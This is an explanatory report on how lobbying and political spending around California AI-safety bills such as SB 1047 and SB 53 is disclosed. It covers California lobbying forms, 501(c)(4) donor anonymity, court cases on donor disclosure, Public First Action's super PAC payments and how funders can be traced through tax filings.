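- It spends $40,000 on social media advertisements that ask Californians to write to their senators about the first bill, and pays a freelance designer $2,000 to produce them.

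A contractor who earns more than $2,000 a month for talking to officials is a lobbyist. If she works for herself, she also counts as a lobbying firm and files Form 625. A group that hires her becomes a lobbyist employer and files Form 635.

The analyst's position depends on how he spends each month.

| Month | Share of time talking to officials | Share of time on all lobbying work | Pay the group reports |
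|---|---|---|---|
| April | 15 percent | 25 percent | $2,250 |
| May | 20 percent | 40 percent | $3,600 |
| June | 5 percent | 8 percent | $0 |

He never reaches the threshold of one-third of his time, so he is not a lobbyist. The group reports nothing for June because he spent less than 10 percent of his time that month on lobbying work. His reportable pay for the quarter is $5,850.

By 31 July, the group's report would show the following amounts.

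| Payment | Amount | How it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lobbyist | $18,500 | By name, as a lobbying firm |
| Analyst's pay | $5,850 | By name, with code S for salary |
| Social media company | $40,000 | By name, with code A for advertising |
| Designer | $2,000 | Only within the total, because it is below $2,500 |
| Total | $66,350 | |

The report also lists both bills if the lobbyist or the analyst discussed them with officials. It does not show that the group supported one and opposed the other, or that all the advertising concerned the first. It does not name any of the group's donors.

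If the same work were on federal bills, the analyst would be a lobbyist under the LDA, because he spent an average of 24 percent of his time on lobbying over the three months. The group would then have to register. Using Method A, it would report the $18,500 fee and, because federal law has no 10 percent cut-off, $6,570 of the analyst's pay. These total $30,000 after rounding, before any benefits or overheads. The report would not include the $42,000 advertising campaign.

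If the California group had not hired the contract lobbyist, it would have been a $5,000 filer. It would have reported the remaining $47,850 on Form 645 but not registered.

### Lobbying on SB 1047 and SB 53

Many well-funded organisations took sides on these two bills. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to SB 1047 in public letters, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* reported that OpenAI had, for the first time, hired lobbyists to oppose AI bills in Sacramento, but not how much it paid them.

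The three sponsors of SB 53 had allies outside AI safety. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the Service Employees International Union and Tech Oversight California among the supporters. The Assembly committee's analysis describes both sides' positions but gives no spending figures.

An organisation that employed a lobbyist or hired a lobbying firm had to file Form 635 each quarter and list the bills it lobbied on. The form gives the organisation's total lobbying spending for the quarter, so it shows how much went to SB 1047 or SB 53 only if the organisation lobbied on nothing else.

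#### Why a total cannot be assigned to one bill

The problem is clear in filings on SB 886, a more recent bill on data centres that Senator Stephen Padilla introduced in January 2026. California Target Book's *California Technology Innovation and Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) collects the lobbying reports that mention the bill. The table gives four clients' payments to outside firms.

| Client | Paid January to March 2026 | Paid since January 2025 | What the firm lobbied on |
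|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Coalition | $26,000 | $130,000 | Nine bills |
| Stack Infrastructure | $10,000 | $37,500 | Four bills, plus data centres and energy with the governor's office |
| City of Imperial | $9,000 | $45,000 | Two bills |
| NRDC Action Fund | $0 | $32,188 | Four bills, plus climate and clean energy |

The Data Center Coalition's $130,000 total is exactly five times its latest quarterly payment, and five quarters had passed since January 2025, so it was probably paying a flat fee that began a year before SB 886 existed. If so, the bill did not raise the coalition's payments, even if its lobbyists spent most of early 2026 on it.

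The City of Imperial's firm listed only SB 886 and a related bill, SB 887, but its $9,000 may not be a good estimate of spending on them. The city's payments follow the same pattern and probably also began before either bill was introduced.

A lobbying report can show zero payments for a quarter in which lobbying took place, because it records money when the client pays, which may be in a different quarter from the work. For example, the NRDC Action Fund's lobbying firm worked on SB 886 in a quarter when the fund paid it nothing.

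Reports from large companies and trade associations are even harder to interpret. Amazon's report for the quarter listed 18 bills, along with "Healthcare; Antitrust; Artificial Intelligence". The Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 53 the year before, listed 45 bills. Nothing suggests that it gave them equal attention, so assigning each an equal share of its total, about 2 percent, could be misleading.

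A group's reported total is more useful as an upper limit on what it spent on any one bill than as an estimate. If an AI company reported $100,000 for a quarter and listed SB 53 among 20 bills, anywhere from almost nothing to all $100,000 could have gone to SB 53. The range is narrower for a group that works on only one or two bills, so small safety groups' spending is easier to estimate than that of the companies opposing them.

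#### Searching by bill number

California reuses bill numbers every two years, and Cal-Access entries do not identify the session. California Target Book warns that a search can therefore find lobbying on an older law with the same number. This could happen with SB 53, because the previous session's SB 53 was a gun storage law that the governor signed in 2024. A gun rights group that listed "SB 53" in early 2025 could have been lobbying on how the state would carry out that law.

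The bill number also doesn't show how the bill changed. By September 2025, amendments to SB 53 had removed its requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The Assembly committee attributed these changes to opponents' concerns and warned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions. An opponent could have won most of what it wanted in the spring and still reported the same bill number every quarter.

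#### Reports that arrive after the decision

The committee heard SB 53 on 11 September 2025, six days after its latest amendments, and Newsom signed it before the end of the month. Reports on lobbying between July and September were not due until 31 October. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, also before reports for that quarter were due. In both cases, legislators voted and the governor decided before anyone had to disclose what they had spent in the final weeks.

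Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments to SB 53. Conversations with that office count as lobbying, but a quarterly report does not show when they took place or who took part.

### Changes to the law and to Cal-Access

California passed a law in 2022, SB 459, that would fill several of these gaps. It is not yet in force. According to the FPPC's *Sections of the Political Reform Act with a Future Operative Date* (2025), the new duties begin one year after the Secretary of State certifies a replacement for Cal-Access. They include:

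- A group that spends $5,000 or more in a quarter on advertisements about a specific bill must report within 72 hours. It must identify the bill and state the position that the advertisement takes.
- Such advertisements must display the name of whoever paid for them.
- In the last 60 days before the legislature adjourns, a group must report within 48 hours if it pays or commits $5,000 or more to a lobbying firm that it was not already using.

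The 48-hour rule would quickly reveal that a company had hired a new lobbying firm to fight an AI bill in August. It would not cover extra work by a firm the company already used, or by its own staff. Advertisements would have to name the nonprofit that bought them but not its donors, because SB 459 exempts them from the rule that makes some election advertisements list their top funders.

The replacement for Cal-Access is years late. Lathan (2026) reported in *California's outdated campaign website still isn't fixed after 10 years* that the state ordered it in 2016 and expected it within three years. The projected cost has reached $92 million. In November 2026, the Secretary of State's office postponed the launch from 16 November to 16 February 2027 because the software was unfinished. If certification comes with the launch, SB 459 will take effect in February 2028 at the earliest, too late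 for any AI bill the legislature considers in 2027.

Newsom signed AB 1736 on 13 July 2026, the only change to lobbying conduct rules he had signed by September 2026. Nakano (2026), in *Legislative Update*, explains that it bars lobbyist employers from creating a false appearance of public support or opposition, and from sending officials messages in the name of an invented person or of a real person who has not agreed. The ban already applied to lobbyists and lobbying firms. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It does not mention $5,000 filers, so it appears not to cover a group that runs an advertising campaign without a lobbyist.

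On 1 September, another bill, AB 2592, was awaiting Newsom's decision after passing both houses without opposition. It would bar anyone convicted of a public corruption offence in the previous 12 years from working as a lobbyist. Neither bill would change the $2,000 and one-third tests or require nonprofits to name their donors.

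## Why donors to 501(c)(4) groups can stay anonymous

Lobbying reports rarely name a group's donors. Tax-exempt groups list large contributions on Schedule B of their tax return, Form 990, but federal law keeps most contributors' names off the public copy. Since 2020, 501(c)(4) groups have not had to give those names to the IRS either.

### What Schedule B contains and who can read it

A 501(c)(4) generally makes an entry on Schedule B for each contributor who gave $5,000 or more in the year. Many charities can use a higher threshold of 2 percent of all the contributions they received.

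Section 6104 makes the returns public but does not authorise the IRS to disclose a contributor's name or address unless the recipient is a private foundation or a political organisation under section 527 of the code, such as a super PAC (LegalFix, *Publicity of information required from certain exempt organizations and certain trusts*). A similar rule covers the copies that a group must show to anyone who asks. Neither rule stops a group from naming its donors voluntarily, as ARI and Encode do.

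Donation amounts are less protected than donors' identities. A Treasury regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, makes the amounts public unless they are likely to identify a contributor. This may be why the amounts are also withheld from the Secure AI Project's public data, since one large gift to such a small group could identify the donor. Withholding them may also be a blanket practice unrelated to this group.

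Donors' names can also become public through a group's application for tax exemption, because the IRS treats any contributors listed there as public. Few donors to 501(c)(4) groups are identified this way, because these groups can notify the IRS that they exist and start work without applying.

| Type of organisation | Does it report donors' names to the government? | Can the public see them? |
|---|---|---|
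| 501(c)(3) public charity | Yes, large donors, to the IRS | No |
| Private foundation | Yes, large donors, to the IRS | Yes |
| 501(c)(4) or 501(c)(6) group | Not on its tax return since the 2020 rule | No |
| Super PAC | Yes, to the FEC | Yes |

Donors to public charities can stay anonymous, as donors to 501(c)(4) groups can. Someone who gives $1 million to a public charity for AI research can keep their name from the public and also get a tax deduction. Private foundations are the exception among charities and must disclose their donors, as the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* confirms. An organisation that calls itself a "foundation" may still be a public charity. Nonprofit Issues' *Must foundation disclose donors' names?* answers a reader who suspected a "foundation" of illegally hiding its donors, but the organisation was a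 public charity and had no duty to publish their names.

What sets a 501(c)(4) apart is its freedom to spend the anonymous money on lobbying and elections.

### The 2020 Treasury rule

501(c)(4) groups used to give the IRS their donors' names and addresses on Schedule B, but the public copy left them out. In July 2018 the IRS announced that the groups could stop reporting this information. The change applied to tax years ending on or after 31 December 2018, according to RSM's *Final regulations governing exempt organizations' donor disclosures* (2020). Montana and New Jersey sued, and a federal judge set the change aside in 2019 because the IRS had not first asked for public comment. The IRS proposed a regulation in September 2019, partly in response to the ruling, according to EY's *Final regulations end donor reporting requirement for non-501(c)(3) organizations* (2020). The IRS published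 the final version, *Guidance Under Section 6033 Regarding the Reporting Requirements of Exempt Organizations* (2020), on 28 May 2020.

CohnReznick's *IRS finalizes rules easing donor reporting requirements for certain exempt organizations* explains that under the rule, 501(c)(4) and 501(c)(6) groups report only donation amounts to the IRS. Charities must still report donors' names. The 501(c)(4) and 501(c)(6) groups must keep donors' names in their own records, so the IRS can ask for them in an audit.

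The IRS argued that it did not need donors' names, since gifts to these groups are not deductible, and that any copy it held could leak. An IRS employee had already released an unredacted Schedule B from the National Organization for Marriage, a group that campaigned against same-sex marriage, and the group's opponents published it in 2012. The government later paid $50,000 to settle the group's lawsuit.

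Critics of the rule replied that the names could help investigators spot foreign money or groups that abused their tax status. The public could not see the names even before the rule, but investigators lost records they could check without alerting the group.

### What the Supreme Court has said about naming donors

Congress could change section 6104 or write a new disclosure law. Three Supreme Court decisions shape how far it could go.

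#### NAACP v. Alabama (1958)

Alabama tried to expel the NAACP for failing to register as an out-of-state corporation, and a state court ordered it to produce its records. The NAACP handed over most of them but refused to identify its ordinary members, and the court fined it $100,000. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NAACP, reasoning that forced disclosure can stop people from joining a group, so a state needs a compelling reason to require it. Alabama said it wanted to know whether the NAACP was doing business in the state without registering, and the names of ordinary members had little to do with that.

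The decision did not give every donor a right to anonymity, because it rested on strong evidence of reprisals and a weak reason for wanting the names. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court upheld disclosure requirements for campaign contributions but allowed exemptions for groups that can show a reasonable probability of threats, harassment or reprisals.

#### Citizens United v. FEC (2010)

Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to advertise it on television during the 2008 primaries. In the Supreme Court case that followed, five justices struck down the ban on corporate election spending, but eight of the nine upheld the disclosure rules. Those rules required anyone spending more than $10,000 a year on certain broadcasts about candidates to report the spending and name some contributors.

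In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court applied "exacting scrutiny", which requires a disclosure rule to have a substantial relation to a sufficiently important government interest. Citizens United argued that the rules should reach only advertisements that tell people how to vote. The Court disagreed, because voters have an interest in knowing who is speaking about a candidate shortly before an election. It cited *Harriss*, the 1954 lobbying case, to show that the government can require disclosure of an activity even when it cannot ban that activity.

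#### Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021)

California required charities to send its attorney general a confidential copy of Schedule B, including donors' names, to help detect fraud. The Court struck down the requirement 6–3. The majority held that even under exacting scrutiny, a disclosure rule must be narrowly tailored to its purpose, although it need not be the least restrictive option.

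California failed that test because it collected the forms from tens of thousands of charities a year and hardly ever used them to start an investigation. It had also put nearly 2,000 of them on a public website by mistake. The Court struck the rule down for every charity, including those with no evidence that their donors would suffer. The ruling went further than *NAACP*, which was based on one group's own experience.

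#### What remains open for lobbying

None of the three cases was about lobbying, and none overruled *Harriss*, so Congress could probably still require 501(c)(4) groups to name some donors who pay for lobbying. After *Bonta*, such a law would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge if it applied only above a high dollar amount, exempted money the group kept in a separate account for other work, and excused donors in real danger. A law that required a group to name every donor because it had once lobbied would be unlikely to survive.

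*Bonta* is also an imperfect guide to how courts would treat a public lobbying register. California wanted donors' names for its own confidential files and rarely used them. Legislators and voters could read a lobbying register, so it would serve its stated purpose, but publication would also expose donors much more than a confidential file does.

A later election case suggests that courts will accept rules that require disclosure of a donor's own donors. San Francisco required some campaign advertisements to name a committee's top donors and, if a donor was itself a committee, that committee's top donors too. In 2023 a federal appeals court applied exacting scrutiny and let the rule stand in *No on E v. Chiu*. No court has settled whether the same reasoning would apply to lobbying.

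### When a 501(c)(4) pays a super PAC

A super PAC that takes money from a 501(c)(4) has to name only the group as the donor, and normally doesn't have to find out where the group's money came from. Critics call money that reaches elections this way "dark money".

The donors behind the 501(c)(4) should become public in some circumstances:

- If a donor gives the group money on the understanding that it will go to the super PAC, the donor is the true source, and federal law forbids anyone to contribute in another's name.
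- If the group buys election advertising itself, it must name the donors who gave for that purpose.
- If elections become the group's major purpose, it must register as a political committee and report its donors like any other.

A careful donor and group can easily avoid each of these. The donor gives for general support without instructions, and the group decides by itself how much to pass on.

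Tax law also prohibits a 501(c)(4) from making election work its primary activity. Groups usually take this to mean that election work must make up less than half of their spending, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

### Public First Action

Public First Action is the largest 501(c)(4) known to have put money into elections to support AI safety. Its founders are Brad Carson, who also co-founded ARI, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. It works with three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and Public First, which is bipartisan.

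#### Anthropic's $40 million

On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving the group $20 million. It said the group would educate the public about AI and promote policies such as transparency rules for the largest developers and export controls on AI chips. Anthropic did not mention any limit on using the money in elections, and many journalists assumed there was none. Bloomberg Government, for example, titled its article *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

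In April, Anthropic told Transformer that it had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. It said so only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law that bans government contractors from making political contributions.

Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million gift on 21 July, and this time it stated the restriction itself. Public First Action may not spend either gift on helping or opposing candidates at any level of government, a broader restriction than the one Anthropic described in April.

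The restriction still allows advertising with political value. Public First Action ran a campaign saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call and urge him to support AI safeguards. Transformer noted that such an advertisement does not necessarily count as election activity under IRS rules. Under the LDA it appears to be grassroots lobbying, so a report using Method A would omit it too. A group that broadcasts an advertisement naming a candidate shortly before an election may have to report the cost to the FEC. The FEC's *PUBLIC FIRST ACTION INC* lists the group as this kind of filer, but these filers have to name only donors who gave to fund such advertising.

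Restricted money can also help with elections indirectly. If Anthropic pays for policy work that other donors would otherwise have funded, those donors' money becomes available for campaigns. Restricted money also raises the amount that the tax rules let a group spend on elections. A group that spends $40 million on public education could, on the usual reading, spend almost $40 million of other people's money on elections. The restriction therefore separates Anthropic from the group's election work less completely than it might seem to, though this doesn't mean that Anthropic broke the restriction or intended that effect.

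#### What the super PACs received

The super PACs' reports show much of what Public First Action gave, but not where it got the money. The figures below come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which uses FEC records; Citation Needed's profile of the network, *Public First*; and Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*.

| Recipient | Received from Public First Action | Period covered |
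|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | $15.4 million | To 30 September 2026 |
| Defending Our Values | At least $4.6 million | To at least 16 April 2026 |
| Public First | $1 million | To 30 September 2026 |
| Latino Victory Fund | $2 million | Before Colorado's June primary |
| Total | At least $23 million | |

The second figure is a minimum. Citation Needed lists seven payments, totalling $7.55 million, to the two party-aligned PACs. It lists only $2.9 million from all sources for Jobs and Democracy at that point, so the rest must have gone to Defending Our Values. That PAC later spent $7.4 million, more than its recorded income of $5.1 million, so it probably received more after that.

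If Public First Action followed Anthropic's restriction, all $23 million came from other donors, none of whom the group has named. The total has grown quickly since April, when Transformer could trace only $5.5 million from unnamed donors to the super PACs.

The public can trace only part of the $20.7 million that Jobs and Democracy raised by the end of September. About three-quarters came from the nonprofit, which does not disclose its donors. Another $4.05 million came from the Public First super PAC, which does. According to Transformer, most of the super PAC's income came from named individuals, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, a researcher there. Jobs and Democracy spent $15 million supporting one candidate, Alex Bores, who lost a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York.

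#### The $80 million

In June 2026 Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million. Other donors would therefore have supplied about $60 million, or a few million less if the group was also counting gifts made directly to its super PACs. Anthropic's July gift would take the total above $100 million.

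Transformer could not confirm the $80 million, and no filing due in 2026 would show whether that figure is correct. The group's Form 990 for 2026 should eventually list its revenue.

When a group's other donors are secret, the one known donor's share can also look larger than it is. Citation Needed describes the network as funded chiefly by Anthropic, and counts only the company's first $20 million. If the group's own figures are right, Anthropic had supplied about a quarter of the money by June and about 40 percent after its second gift, none of it for candidates. Still, Anthropic's name helped the group. Transformer argued that Public First looked like a match for its better-funded opponents because people assumed Anthropic was paying for elections.

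#### A payment that appeared after the vote

The $2 million for Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latino candidates, put another group between the donors and the advertisements. The super PAC spent $1 million on advertisements for Manny Rutinel, a Democrat running for a House seat in Colorado, and $1 million against his opponent, Shannon Bird. According to Transformer, the advertisements dealt with immigration, prescription drug costs and voting rights and did not appear to focus on AI.

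Voters could see that Latino Victory Fund had paid for the campaign, but not that Public First Action had paid Latino Victory Fund, because the PAC's report was not due until July, after the primary. Public First Action confirmed the payment when Transformer asked, but said that it "did not pay for any particular expenditures" and that Latino Victory Fund chose the advertisements. Legally, money given without instructions is an ordinary contribution.

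Transformer acknowledged that the arrangement was legal. Latino Victory Fund had endorsed Rutinel in October 2025, so it was not a front created for the purpose. Even so, when voters cast their ballots, they did not know that an AI group was involved or who funded that group. The July report disclosed the AI group's involvement but not its funders.

#### The autumn reports

*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article from October, reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 races. The figure combines money with different degrees of disclosure. Some came from researchers who gave under their own names, such as Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI. Guardrails Alliance, a safety group, had raised $11.7 million between a super PAC and a 501(c)(4), but Curi did not report how much each raised.

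After the election, Gage (2026) used Transformer's data in *The AI factions* to estimate that super PACs favouring AI safety or opposing the industry had spent $44.4 million by 6 November, compared with $27.9 million by those on the industry's side. These totals cover advertising and similar spending by super PACs, so they do not show how much of the money originally came from unnamed donors.

Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that Public First had just given another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. The super PAC called Public First had less than $500,000 at the end of September, so the money probably came from the nonprofit. If it did, the nonprofit's known payments to super PACs total at least $26 million.

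Payments made in the last weeks before an election take the longest to appear in public reports. The final reports before the November vote covered money up to 14 October, and the next ones were due on 3 December. Some outside groups waited until after 14 October to act visibly so that they would not be detected before the election, according to a New York Times report described in Political Wire's *Dark Money and Sly Tricks Were Everywhere* (2026). The Times had earlier found at least $26 million that a group of Democratic super PACs attributed to a nonprofit only weeks old, according to Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026).

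AI groups account for a small part of the political spending by nonprofits with undisclosed donors. Legum (2026), in *$1.4 billion in dark money*, found that these nonprofits had put $1.4 billion into the midterms, over six times as much as in 2018. Public First Action's $23 million is less than 2 percent of that total.

### The arguments over naming donors

The main argument for naming donors is that people judge a message partly by who is behind it. A Colorado voter might have reacted differently to an advertisement about immigration after learning that a group focused on AI had funded it. A member of Congress might give less weight to a campaign for AI rules after learning that a company with a stake in those rules was paying for it. Critics have suggested that Anthropic favours rules that would help its business. Anthropic replied in its February announcement that good rules mean more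 scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency laws should spare smaller developers. People can weigh both claims because Anthropic disclosed its gift, which they can't do when a donor is anonymous.

Disclosing donors' names also makes other laws easier to enforce. Foreign nationals and federal contractors may not contribute to super PACs, but if one of them gives to a 501(c)(4) that later funds a super PAC, nothing in the public reports would raise suspicion. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calls for stronger transparency rules so that the public can trace the money. It counts Anthropic among the industry's big donors, alongside OpenAI and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, regardless of their positions on regulation.

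In April, Transformer criticized Public First Action's secrecy partly as hypocrisy, because the group lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, named all its donors, though Leading the Future's offshoot, Build American AI, did not.

The charge of hypocrisy is weaker than it first appears because, as Transformer itself conceded, secret AI development and secret campaign gifts pose very different dangers. A developer's safety tests can reveal a risk to the public, while a donor list shows who is funding efforts to persuade people. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 to the super PAC under his own name, told Transformer that the group's use of a 501(c)(4) "seems pretty standard". He is right, but a practice being standard doesn't show that the group should follow it.

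One argument for anonymity is that it protects donors from retaliation. In 2014 Brendan Eich resigned as chief executive of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, after protests over $1,000 he had given in 2008 to a California campaign against same-sex marriage. The state's disclosure rules had made the gift public. Donors to AI safety groups also have reason to worry, because many work for AI companies and some support laws that their employers oppose. Curi also reported that allies of President Trump had started a campaign against Anthropic and against safety advocates with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good.

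Many AI researchers have given openly, and the Public First super PAC's donors include employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Supporters of disclosure can cite these donations, but the donations are weak evidence that disclosure is harmless, since anyone who was afraid would have given to the nonprofit instead, or not at all. Courts can exempt groups from disclosure if their donors face real threats, though a new group may struggle to produce evidence before anything has happened.

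Disclosure is also meant to put some pressure on donors. According to Curi, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future partly because OpenAI staff objected. A supporter of disclosure would say the staff held a powerful person to account, while an opponent would say they punished a colleague for his political views. Anyone who welcomes this outcome but wants anonymity for donors to safety groups needs a reason to treat those donors differently from Brockman. The size of the gift may be one, because a $25 million donor has far more influence than a $1,000 donor and usually more protection.

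Donors may want to hide a gift from relatives or fundraisers even if they don't fear reprisal. FEC reports publish a donor's employer and occupation, and they stay online indefinitely. A high disclosure threshold would protect the privacy of most of these donors. It would not satisfy people who regard private association as a right whatever the amount, or who think arguments should be judged on their merits. The Supreme Court took a similar view of anonymous leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), though that case involved one woman opposing a local school tax, which is far smaller in scale than a campaign costing millions of dollars.

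The case for naming donors looks strongest where a 501(c)(4) gives money to a super PAC. Someone who gave the same money directly would have to be named, and giving it through a nonprofit creates no better claim to privacy. The case is weakest for research and general education, where Transformer also saw no vital need for disclosure. Lobbying falls in between. A safety group could act on this distinction without waiting for Congress by paying for election work only with money from donors who agree to be named and keeping other gifts in a separate account.

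### The DISCLOSE Act

The DISCLOSE Act is the main federal proposal to name donors behind political nonprofits. Democrats introduced it in 2010 in response to *Citizens United*. The House passed it that year, but the Senate's 59–39 vote to take it up fell one short of the 60 needed. A newer version failed in the Senate on a 49–49 vote in September 2022, and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse reintroduced the bill in 2023. It has not become law, and any version still pending will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

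The 2022 version would have applied to a 501(c)(4) that spent more than $10,000 on campaigns in a two-year election cycle, including money given to super PACs. The group would have had to report the spending within 24 hours and name everyone who had given it $10,000 or more during the cycle. It could have left out donors who had forbidden it in writing to spend their money on campaigns, if it kept that money in a separate account.

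Under such a law, Public First Action's first payment to Defending Our Values, $50,000 in December 2025, would have required Public First Action to file a report naming its large unrestricted donors. These probably include most of those behind the $60 million, though possibly not Anthropic, because the company's gifts were restricted. The law would do little to show who pays for lobbying, because a 501(c)(4) that met with senators about AI bills and stayed out of elections could still keep all its donors secret.

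According to Gage, the bill's prospects in the House have improved since Democrats gained more than 40 seats in November 2026. It would still need 60 votes in the Senate, where no Republican voted for it in 2022.

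## How funders can be traced through other records

The public copy of a 501(c)(4) group's tax return leaves out its donors' names. But tax-exempt organisations have to list the grants they make, so a gift from one of them may appear in the giver's own return.

### Grant lists in givers' tax returns

A private foundation lists every grant it paid during the year on Form 990-PF, with the recipient's name and address, the purpose and the amount. It also lists grants it has approved but not yet paid. The first page of Omidyar Network Fund's *Return of Private Foundation* for 2024 is marked "Open to Public Inspection".

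Public charities and 501(c)(4) groups report grants of more than $5,000 to organisations in the United States on Schedule I of Form 990, which also gives each recipient's tax number. ProPublica reproduces one Schedule I that lists a $75,000 grant to the National Vote at Home Coalition, with its tax number and 501(c)(4) status. Searching by tax number is more reliable than searching by name, since groups like Encode appear under several names.

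The best place to look for a lobbying group's funders is often another 501(c)(4)'s Schedule I, because tax rules make private foundations and charities less likely to pay for lobbying.

### Lists that funders publish

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, publishes a database of its grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises funding rounds, mainly for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and publishes the results of each one. Lists like these often appear before the tax returns and can include gifts that would not appear on any return.

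Funders' grant listings do not prove that a grant was paid. Open Philanthropy's entries describe grants it "recommended", and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) warns that some grants might fall through for practical reasons.

The same announcement shows how a recipient can be hard to find in tax records. It lists $50,000 for Encode Justice but names the March On Foundation as the charity receiving the money. Projects often receive money through another charity, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. A funder's Schedule I would list the grant under the sponsor's name and mention Encode, if at all, only in the purpose column.

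### Where the trail ends

How far a reader can follow the money depends on who gave it.

| Giver | Public record of the gift | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Form 990-PF | Little, because the foundation must also name its own large donors |
| Public charity | Schedule I | The charity's donors |
| Another 501(c)(4) group | Schedule I | The other group's donors |
| Donor-advised fund | Schedule I of the charity that runs the fund | The person who recommended the grant |
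| Limited liability company (LLC) | None | The gift, and often the company's owners |
| Individual | None | The gift |

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor takes a tax deduction when the money goes in and later recommends grants, which the charity makes in its own name. The charity's Schedule I lists each grant among thousands of others and doesn't show which account it came from. Tax law makes it difficult for these funds to give to 501(c)(4) groups, so they matter more as a source of money for the groups' sister charities.

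An LLC is not tax-exempt and files no public return. Omidyar Network, which ARI lists as a supporter, works through both a foundation and an LLC. If the foundation paid ARI, its Form 990-PF would show the grant. If the LLC paid, ARI's own list might be the only public sign of the payment. Companies can also hide where money goes. Birnbaum (2026) reported a complaint alleging that two super PACs on the AI industry's side had put over 90 percent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies, concealing who ultimately received it.

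When one 501(c)(4) funds another, public records identify the funding group but not its donors. Open Philanthropy Action Fund, the 501(c)(4) arm of Open Philanthropy, received $79.3 million in contributions in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. Its directors that year included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple are Open Philanthropy's main funders, so they probably supplied most of the money, but the public return does not confirm this.

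Very small funders can also be missed, because an organisation that takes in less than $50,000 a year generally files only a short electronic notice that does not list its grants.

### How long the records take

If a foundation gives a group money in January 2026 and both use the calendar year for tax, their returns for that year are due on 17 May 2027, because the 15th is a Saturday. That is 16 months after the gift. A six-month extension moves the deadline to 15 November 2027, 22 months after the gift. A gift made in December 2026 would be in the same returns, due 5 months after the gift, or 11 with the extension.

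The giver's return can be due sooner if its financial year ends earlier. A foundation whose year ends on 30 June would have had to report the January gift by 16 November 2026, unless it took an extension.

Chains of gifts take longer to trace. If a 501(c)(4) received the money in January 2026 and passed it to a second group a year later, the second payment would appear on a return due in May 2028, or November 2028 with an extension.

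Returns also take time to reach the public after a group files them. The IRS received the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's first return on 15 November 2024, and Cause IQ added the figures to its page *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* eight weeks later, on 9 January 2025. ARI's return for 2023 did not appear on Cause IQ until June 2025. Anyone who cannot wait can ask the group for a copy.

When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, these delays meant that the bill's sponsors did not yet have to file any return covering money they had raised that year.

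### Tracing the Center for AI Safety Action Fund

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund formed in July 2023. Its first return shows revenue of $718,870 and expenses of $139,139, and its 2024 return lists the same figures for the previous year. In 2024, revenue rose to $3,577,153 and expenses to $2,394,762, according to Siviq. All but $44,787 of the 2024 revenue came from contributions.

The first matching grant was $600,000 to the Action Fund from Tallinn, made through an entity called Survival and Flourishing .Com. It is listed in the results of a funding round from the second half of 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The same row lists two smaller recommendations, $22,125 and $397,875, but according to the footnotes, the $600,000 was an advance that replaced them. Adding all three amounts would give $1,020,000, more than the Action Fund's entire revenue that year.

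That equals 83 percent of the Action Fund's 2023 revenue, if Tallinn paid it before the year ended. He probably did, because SFF awards these advances before a round finishes.

In its 2024 round, SFF listed $1,621,000 from Tallinn for the Action Fund. He had already paid $1,120,000 of this as an advance, and the remaining $501,000 might not have arrived until 2025. The Action Fund's return shows no unpaid grants at the end of 2024, so its 2024 revenue would not include any money that arrived later.

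| | 2023 | 2024 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 | $4,296,023 |
| Grants matched to Tallinn | $600,000 | $1,120,000 to $1,621,000 | $1,720,000 to $2,221,000 |
| Share of revenue | 83 percent | 31 to 45 percent | 40 to 52 percent |
| Contributions not matched to a donor | $118,870 | $1.9 million to $2.4 million | $2.0 million to $2.5 million |

These matches come from lists that the funder, SFF, disclosed voluntarily, not from a tax return. Without those lists, this search would not have linked any of the money to a funder. The most obvious institutional giver to check is Open Philanthropy Action Fund, but none of the 29 grants on its 2024 return went to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

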